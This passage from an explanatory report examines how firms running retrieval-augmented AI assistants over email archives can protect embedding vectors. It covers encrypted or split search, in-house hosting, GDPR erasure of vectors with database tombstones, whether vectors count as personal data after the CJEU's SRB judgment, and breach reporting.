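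Adding noise to the question takes the least computation, but it hides little if the noise is small. RemoteRAG searches unencrypted vectors with a slightly altered question, then ranks the results using Paillier encryption. *Spruce* (2026) tested a version with 768 numbers per vector and the privacy parameter ε set to 15,360. The average length of the noise was therefore 768/15,360, or 0.05, less than a fifth of the length at which vec2text failed. The host would still see a vector very close to the original question.

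Another method splits each vector between two servers run by companies that the firm trusts not to cooperate. For example, the question (2, 1, 2) can be split into (7, −3, 4) and (−5, 4, −2), each of which looks random on its own. For the dismissal chunk (1, 2, 2), one server gets 7 − 6 + 8 = 9 and the other gets −5 + 8 − 4 = −1. The firm adds the two results and gets 8. *Spruce* splits the stored vectors too, which requires the servers to exchange messages. On four collections, *Spruce* took 61 to 1,090 milliseconds per question and kept 94% to 97% of search quality, while RemoteRAG took 5 to 14 seconds on the same machine. If the two companies combine their shares, they can read everything.

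The firm must also hide which chunk it fetches after the search. *Quantization Enables Private Dense Retrieval against Malicious Service Providers* does this with one more multiplication. The client sends an encrypted list with a 1 for the chunk it wants and a 0 for every other chunk, and the server multiplies the list by the whole collection. The server can't skip a chunk without learning that the client didn't want it, so the work grows with the size of the archive.

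Opening decoy groups along with the real ones is a less resource-intensive way to hide queries. In the system that Isozaki and colleagues built, the host sees which groups the client opens. From these choices alone, a simulated observer recovered 72% of the nearest neighbours of each large group. Random decoys failed when a question was repeated, because only the real groups appeared every time. Always opening the same decoys with a given group cut the share to about 2%, but the client had to fetch more data.

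### What Shadow Queries hides

Shadow Queries, the defense by Feng and colleagues, stores the vectors of ten invented questions in place of each document's own vector. This hides part of the documents' wording. Despite its name, the method doesn't hide what users ask, because the host receives each user's question as an ordinary vector and can see which stored vectors match it.

A language model with 32 billion parameters writes candidate questions for each document. To avoid near-duplicates, the program sorts them into clusters and keeps one at random from each. In the experiments, the model wrote only ten candidates and the program kept all ten, so this step removed nothing. The firm has to keep the table that links vectors to documents away from the host. With that table, the host could collect the ten questions for each email without guessing which belonged together.

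The earlier comparison, in which average search quality fell by about 4%, used documents cut to 32 tokens. On scientific abstracts, Feng and colleagues also varied the set-up:

| Set-up | Search quality (NDCG@10), ordinary vectors | With shadow queries |
|---|---|---|
| 32 tokens, 1 question per document | 0.243 | 0.174 |
| 32 tokens, 5 questions | 0.243 | 0.234 |
| 32 tokens, 10 questions | 0.243 | 0.281 |
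| Full abstracts, 10 questions | 0.592 | 0.649 |
| 32 tokens, 10 questions, another embedding model | 0.090 | 0.134 |

Search on full abstracts improved, which is encouraging for email chunks of normal length. However, this result comes from only 100 searches of a single collection, and Feng and colleagues couldn't test inversion on text that long because their attack handles only 32 tokens.

The paper doesn't report how long generating the questions takes. If each chunk took one second of GPU time, 3 million chunks would take 833 GPU-hours and cost about $830 at $1 per hour. This step also requires giving the language model the full text of every email, so using an outside provider for it would expose more than the database did.

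### Running everything in-house

A firm can avoid having to hide vectors from a host by running the search on its own hardware. In tests by Kermarrec and colleagues, a server without a GPU answered 49 questions per second over 8.8 million unencrypted vectors. A million-email archive has about a third as many vectors, so one machine of that class should be enough for the search. The firm also needs to run an open embedding model. Renting a GPU for it around the clock would cost $8,760 a year at the assumed $1 per hour, but would bring back an outside host. Staff time for updates, backups and monitoring will probably cost more than the hardware.

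The firm still has to trust its administrators and the makers of its software. It also has to secure the server itself, and the open Chroma databases show how often people get that wrong. If an outside provider still runs the language model, that provider continues to receive the questions and the retrieved chunks.

The table shows how each option affects the parties who could obtain stored data. The second and third columns apply if the firm encrypts the chunk text and metadata separately and only its application has the key.

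| Party | Disk encryption | Distance-preserving encryption | Homomorphic encryption of vectors and questions | Secure hardware | In-house model and database |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider who finds an open server | Remains | Sees approximate distances | Removed | Remains | Remains |
| Thief of a backup | Removed | Sees approximate distances | Removed | Removed | Remains |
| Embedding provider | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains, unless the model runs inside | Removed |
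| Hosting provider | Remains | Sees distances and search patterns | Usually sees search patterns | Removed, except for attacks on the hardware | Removed |
| Administrator without the key | Remains | Sees distances and search patterns | Usually sees search patterns | Mostly removed | Remains |
| Ordinary user | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains |

Shadow Queries leaves all of these parties in place, but it reduces how much wording the host and the administrator could recover if they get only the vectors.

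For an archive of a few million chunks, in-house hosting with encrypted disks and backups is simpler than encrypted search and involves fewer outside parties. Encrypted search is more useful when a firm has to use an outside host, or when the person searching and the owner of the documents don't trust each other. Secure hardware is more practical for a hosted assistant that must answer quickly.

Encryption doesn't stop an ordinary user from getting the text, because the system has to decrypt the relevant chunks to answer a question. An employee who sends 250 extraction queries gets the same text from an encrypted database as from an unencrypted one, and a colleague in Leeds can still ask about Reyes. Only the permission filter, or leaving Marsh's email out of the index, prevents the assistant from answering.

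## Deleting vectors and meeting data protection law

Suppose Jana Weber, a buyer in the manufacturing firm's Hamburg office, leaves and asks the firm to erase her emails. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain cases, such as when an organisation no longer needs it. The firm can refuse to erase messages that it must keep by law or needs for a legal claim, such as emails about a disputed supply contract. Her colleagues in Leeds come under the UK's version of the GDPR, and British courts are not bound by recent EU judgments.

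A reason to keep an email in the archive may not justify keeping it in the assistant's index. In October 2025, the DSK, the joint conference of Germany's federal and state data protection authorities, published guidance on RAG titled *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode*. The DSK tells organisations to check whether embedding a text still serves the text's original purpose, because embedding prepares it for a language model and for search by meaning. The firm could therefore keep the contract emails in its archive but remove them from the index.

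### What the firm has to delete

| Place | What may remain of Weber's emails | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Mail archive | Messages in her mailbox and in recipients' mailboxes | Delete them, or exclude from indexing those the firm must keep |
| Vector database | Chunks, vectors and metadata | Delete by record ID |
| Other people's threads | Her words, quoted in replies | Cut the quotation and embed the rest again |
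| Caches | Vectors stored under a fingerprint of the text, and finished answers | Look up the fingerprints, and clear the answers |
| Logs | Her questions, and chunks retrieved for other people | Delete by account and by chunk ID |
| Backups and exports | Everything up to the date of the copy | Let them expire, and repeat the deletion after any restore |

The firm should first stop the indexing software from reading Weber's messages, or its next run will create the records again. It should calculate the fingerprints while it still has the text. Before deleting each chunk's vector, it can also use the vector to search for close copies, because a search by sender misses messages in which others quoted her.

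A firm can't cut a quotation out of a vector. If a chunk contains three sentences by Okafor and two by Weber, the embedding model calculated every number in the vector from all five. To delete Weber's sentences, the firm has to remove them from the text, embed the other three and replace the whole record.

If the firm has trained a model on its mail, deleting records doesn't remove what the model learned from them. The DSK considers the problem of upholding people's rights over data inside language models largely unsolved. It sees vector databases as much easier to deal with, because an organisation can find and delete individual entries.

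### Why a deleted vector can stay in the index

Many databases delete an entry in two stages. In an HNSW index, removing a vector immediately would break links that searches follow. Suppose the links lead from an email about parking to an email of Weber's, and from Weber's email to one about the Hamburg lease. If the database removed Weber's email immediately, a search that started at the parking email might never reach the lease email.

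jin's *Tombstone-based deletions for streaming HNSW updates*, the developer's notes for a small open-source search library, explains that finding replacement links takes a lot of computation and that careless removal makes searches miss results. The library therefore marks the entry with a "tombstone", leaves it out of the results and repairs the links later. Until then, a search may still pass through Weber's email, so the index must keep her vector to determine where the search goes next.

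Qdrant's *Optimizer*, part of that database's documentation, describes a similar delay. Qdrant divides records into segments and at first only marks deleted ones. By default, it rebuilds a segment to clear them out when more than 20% of the segment's records are marked and the segment has at least 1,000 records. If Weber's mailbox is as large as the average Enron one, it has 10,350 chunks, which in an archive of 3 million chunks is

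10,350 / 3,000,000 = 0.345%

If leavers' records were spread evenly and nothing else caused a rebuild, 58 people would have to leave before the marked share passed 20%. Qdrant also rebuilds segments for other reasons, such as merging small ones, and every rebuild removes marked records. But a segment of old mail that no longer changes could go a long time without a rebuild.

The firm can lower the threshold. At 0.1%, Weber's departure alone would trigger a rebuild if her records were spread evenly, though Qdrant would then spend more time rebuilding. Changing certain index settings also makes Qdrant rebuild existing segments, which can take a long time in a large collection.

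Weaviate cleans up tombstones more often, starting every 300 seconds by default, according to its *Vector index*. Each cleanup takes longer as the index grows. Administrators can set a minimum number of tombstones per cleanup to avoid unnecessary runs. For databases with 300 million records per shard (a section of the database), Weaviate suggests starting with a minimum of 1 million. With that setting, Weaviate would probably not remove Weber's 10,350 tombstones until almost 990,000 more had accumulated.

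Keyword indexes can have the same problem. Elastic's *Lucene's Handling of Deleted Documents* explains that Lucene, a widely used search library, marks documents as deleted but frees their space only when it merges segments. Words that occur only in deleted documents also stay in the index until then. An account number that appeared only in Weber's emails could therefore remain in the index after the emails are deleted.

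### Checking that the deletion worked

The usual checks show whether users can still find a record, not whether it is still on the disk. Advice on the Pinecone community forum is to keep requesting the index statistics until the record count falls to the expected level. That confirms that the service no longer counts the records but does not show whether backups still contain them.

Since version 1.17, Qdrant has reported how many segments are waiting for a rebuild. Segments can still contain records marked as deleted when this count is zero. Under the default settings, for example, a segment with 0.345% of its records marked doesn't need a rebuild, so Qdrant lists it as idle.

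Deleted vectors may remain on disk even after a cleanup finishes. In *Disk usage for weaviate and tombstone cleanup*, a Weaviate user, ilsg, reported that disk use did not fall after they deleted several hundred thousand vectors and saw a cleanup message in the log. This doesn't prove that the vectors survived, because databases can keep freed space for reuse.

A firm that runs its own database can do a stronger test on a copy:

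1. **Plant a record.** Store an invented email containing a made-up word, and note its ID and vector.
2. **Delete it.** Use the same procedure as for Weber's emails.
3. **Query the database.** Request the ID and search for the word from an administrator's account. Neither should return anything.
4. **Search the files.** Look on the disk for the made-up word and for the first four numbers of the vector. At 4 bytes each, they form a 16-byte sequence that is very unlikely to occur by chance. Compressed files need unpacking first, and shortened copies of the vector need a separate search.
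5. **Repeat the search** after a rebuild, then restore a backup and check that the system deletes the record again.

Customers of a hosted database can't inspect its disks, so they depend on the host's written commitments.

The DSK's guidance doesn't address tombstones or backups, so it leaves open whether a record marked as deleted counts as erased. The GDPR normally gives the firm one month to tell Weber what it has done. The safest course is to force a rebuild within that month and tell her when the last backup containing her emails will expire.

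### Keeping the vectors without the text

Elaasar and Lopes warn that organisations may unintentionally retain recoverable text when they keep only embeddings to follow the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, which limits personal data to what an organisation needs. A firm might, for example, delete old emails but keep their vectors to track what customers complain about.

Deleting the text still helps, but a vector kept for ten years must also be safe against attacks developed in that time. If the firm only wants to follow trends, it can keep monthly counts of complaints on each topic and delete the vectors.

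Removing the record IDs as well would make Weber's vectors harder to find when she asks for erasure. The GDPR relaxes some duties for an organisation that can show it cannot identify the person, unless that person supplies information that lets it do so. Weber could send the firm a copy of an old email, and the firm could embed the copy and match it to the stored vector. A successful match would also undermine any claim that the vectors were anonymous.

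### When data counts as personal

The GDPR applies to a vector stored without its text only if the vector is personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A person is identifiable if anyone has, and is reasonably likely to use, a means of identifying them directly or indirectly. That likelihood depends on the cost and time required, the technology available and how that technology is developing.

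The leading recent case on this test concerns comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a failed Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, collected the comments and sent 1,104 of them to the consultancy Deloitte. Each comment had a random code that only the SRB could link to a name. Some commenters complained that the SRB hadn't told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed with them, but the EU's General Court annulled its decision.

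In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU overturned the General Court's judgment. The case concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, but the Court interprets those rules and the GDPR in the same way. Four parts of its reasoning matter for vectors:

- **Opinions relate to their authors.** The comments expressed personal views, so the EDPS didn't have to examine their content, purpose or effects to establish a link with the people who wrote them.
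- **The answer can differ between holders.** The comments were personal data for the SRB, which had the names. They might not be for Deloitte, provided it couldn't undo the protection or identify the authors in another way, such as by cross-checking with other information.
- **Some means don't count.** The Court disregards a method of identification if the law prohibits it or if it would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and work.
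- **Passing data on can change the answer.** If an organisation gives impersonal data to someone who can identify the people concerned, the data becomes personal for the recipient and, indirectly, for the organisation.

According to the Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the SRB's duty to inform people about the recipients of their data depended on whether the SRB itself could identify them when it collected their comments. The duty therefore applied even if Deloitte could not identify anyone. The Court sent the case back to the General Court.

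### Two readings for vectors

On the first reading, a vector is personal data for anyone able to invert it. A host that stores ordinary vectors from a public embedding model is better placed to identify people than Deloitte was. Deloitte could read the comments but needed the SRB's list to find the names. The host can use the public model without the firm's help, and the recovered text may itself contain Weber's name. Training an inverter costs about $300, which is hard to call disproportionate.

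On the second reading, the same vector may not be personal data for a recipient without such means. This argument is most convincing if the firm encrypts the vectors and keeps the key. It is weaker if the host simply has no interest in inverting them, because the test also covers methods that a holder could reasonably be expected to use.

The table applies the Court's conditions to common set-ups. These are inferences, since the judgment concerned readable comments and not embeddings.

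| Holder | Means of identification | Personal data for that holder? |
|---|---|---|
| The firm | The original emails, or a table linking vectors to them | Yes |
| Host with vectors and senders' names | The names | Yes |
| Host with vectors from a public model | Search by meaning and inversion | Probably, especially for short emails |
| Host with secretly rotated vectors | Known texts, or matching a large archive to a public model | Uncertain |
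| Host with fully encrypted vectors and no key | Perhaps patterns in the searches | Probably not |

### Guidance and proposed changes

The DSK says an organisation needs a legal basis for a RAG system if the documents contain personal data, because the embedding model processes that data and the organisation then stores it in the vector database. The DSK also recommends removing or anonymising personal data that the system doesn't need.

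The guidance is less helpful for vectors stored without their text. People have rights over the vector database "soweit" (insofar as) it contains personal data, but the guidance doesn't settle whether a vector alone contains any. In the DSK's main scenario, the organisation stores text chunks with their vectors on its own machines. The guidance mentions membership inference as a risk but doesn't discuss embedding inversion.

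The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) in July 2026. The draft follows the Court in accepting that data may be anonymous for one organisation but not for another. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) reports that the final version will replace a 2014 opinion. The consultation ran until 30 October 2026, so the text may still change.

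Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPB's Draft Guidelines* (2026), another law firm's summary, highlights the advice to reassess anonymised data periodically, since identification may become easier as AI develops. A company that considers its vectors anonymous should therefore test them again whenever researchers publish a stronger attack on its embedding model or on the method it uses to protect the vectors.

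The European Commission also proposed amending the definition of personal data in November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that would simplify EU digital law. IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026) reports that the Commission cited the SRB judgment, and that a draft from the Council, which represents the member states, dropped the amendment in February 2026.

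The Council agreed its position in October. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the position would keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation, the separation of data from the information that identifies people. The Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, so firms should apply the existing definition.

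### What to put in the host's contract

If the vectors are personal data for the host, the host is normally a "processor", a company that handles personal data on another organisation's behalf. The GDPR requires a contract that obliges the host to follow the firm's instructions, secure the data, get approval for its own suppliers and help with requests such as Weber's. The host must also delete or return the data when the service ends.

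For vectors, the firm should add a contract deadline for the rebuild that removes records after a deletion request, and another for removing them from backups. The contract should cover caches and compressed copies, and forbid the host from training models on the vectors.

If the host cannot identify anyone, it may argue that it doesn't need a processor contract. The firm must then ensure that the host doesn't receive the text, the senders' names or the key, and doesn't try to invert the vectors or pass them to anyone else. A promise not to invert them helps but is probably not enough on its own, because the Court required that Deloitte be unable to undo the protection. The argument also fails if the host supplies the embedding model and so sees the text.

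In either case, the firm should name the host, or at least the type of company, when it tells employees who receives their data. Signing a processor contract anyway is safer, because the firm then won't have to renegotiate if a new attack or a leaked key gives the host the means to identify people.

### Reporting stolen vectors

Suppose a thief copies a firm's hosted database, which contains only vectors and record IDs. Under the GDPR, the host, as a processor, must tell the firm about the breach without undue delay. The firm must then notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, generally counted from the host's report, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must also inform the people affected if the risk to them is high.

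The second reading may exempt the host, but probably not the firm. Because the firm has the emails, the vectors are personal data for the firm, whatever the host can do with them. The contract should therefore require the host to report every theft of vectors, even if the host considers them anonymous. The firm also shouldn't assume that a legal ban on inverting the vectors will deter a thief.

What remains is to judge the risk. The firm should find out:

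- which embedding model produced the vectors, and whether outsiders can use it
- how many chunks are short, and which sensitive subjects they cover
- whether the thief also took names, dates or a key
- whether the stolen files include records that the database had marked as deleted but not yet removed

The last point could affect Weber even after the firm has told her that her emails are gone.

A firm may not have to inform individuals about a theft of strongly encrypted data if the thief doesn't have the key, because the GDPR exempts data that unauthorised people can't understand. An ordinary embedding has no key and fits that exception poorly, even though nobody can read it directly. Neither the DSK's guidance nor the SRB judgment addresses the theft of vectors alone, so the firm should record its reasoning and report the theft if in doubt.

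The Digital Omnibus would also simplify breach reporting requirements and create a single place to report cybersecurity and data incidents, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. Until the EU adopts the package, the 72-hour deadline applies.
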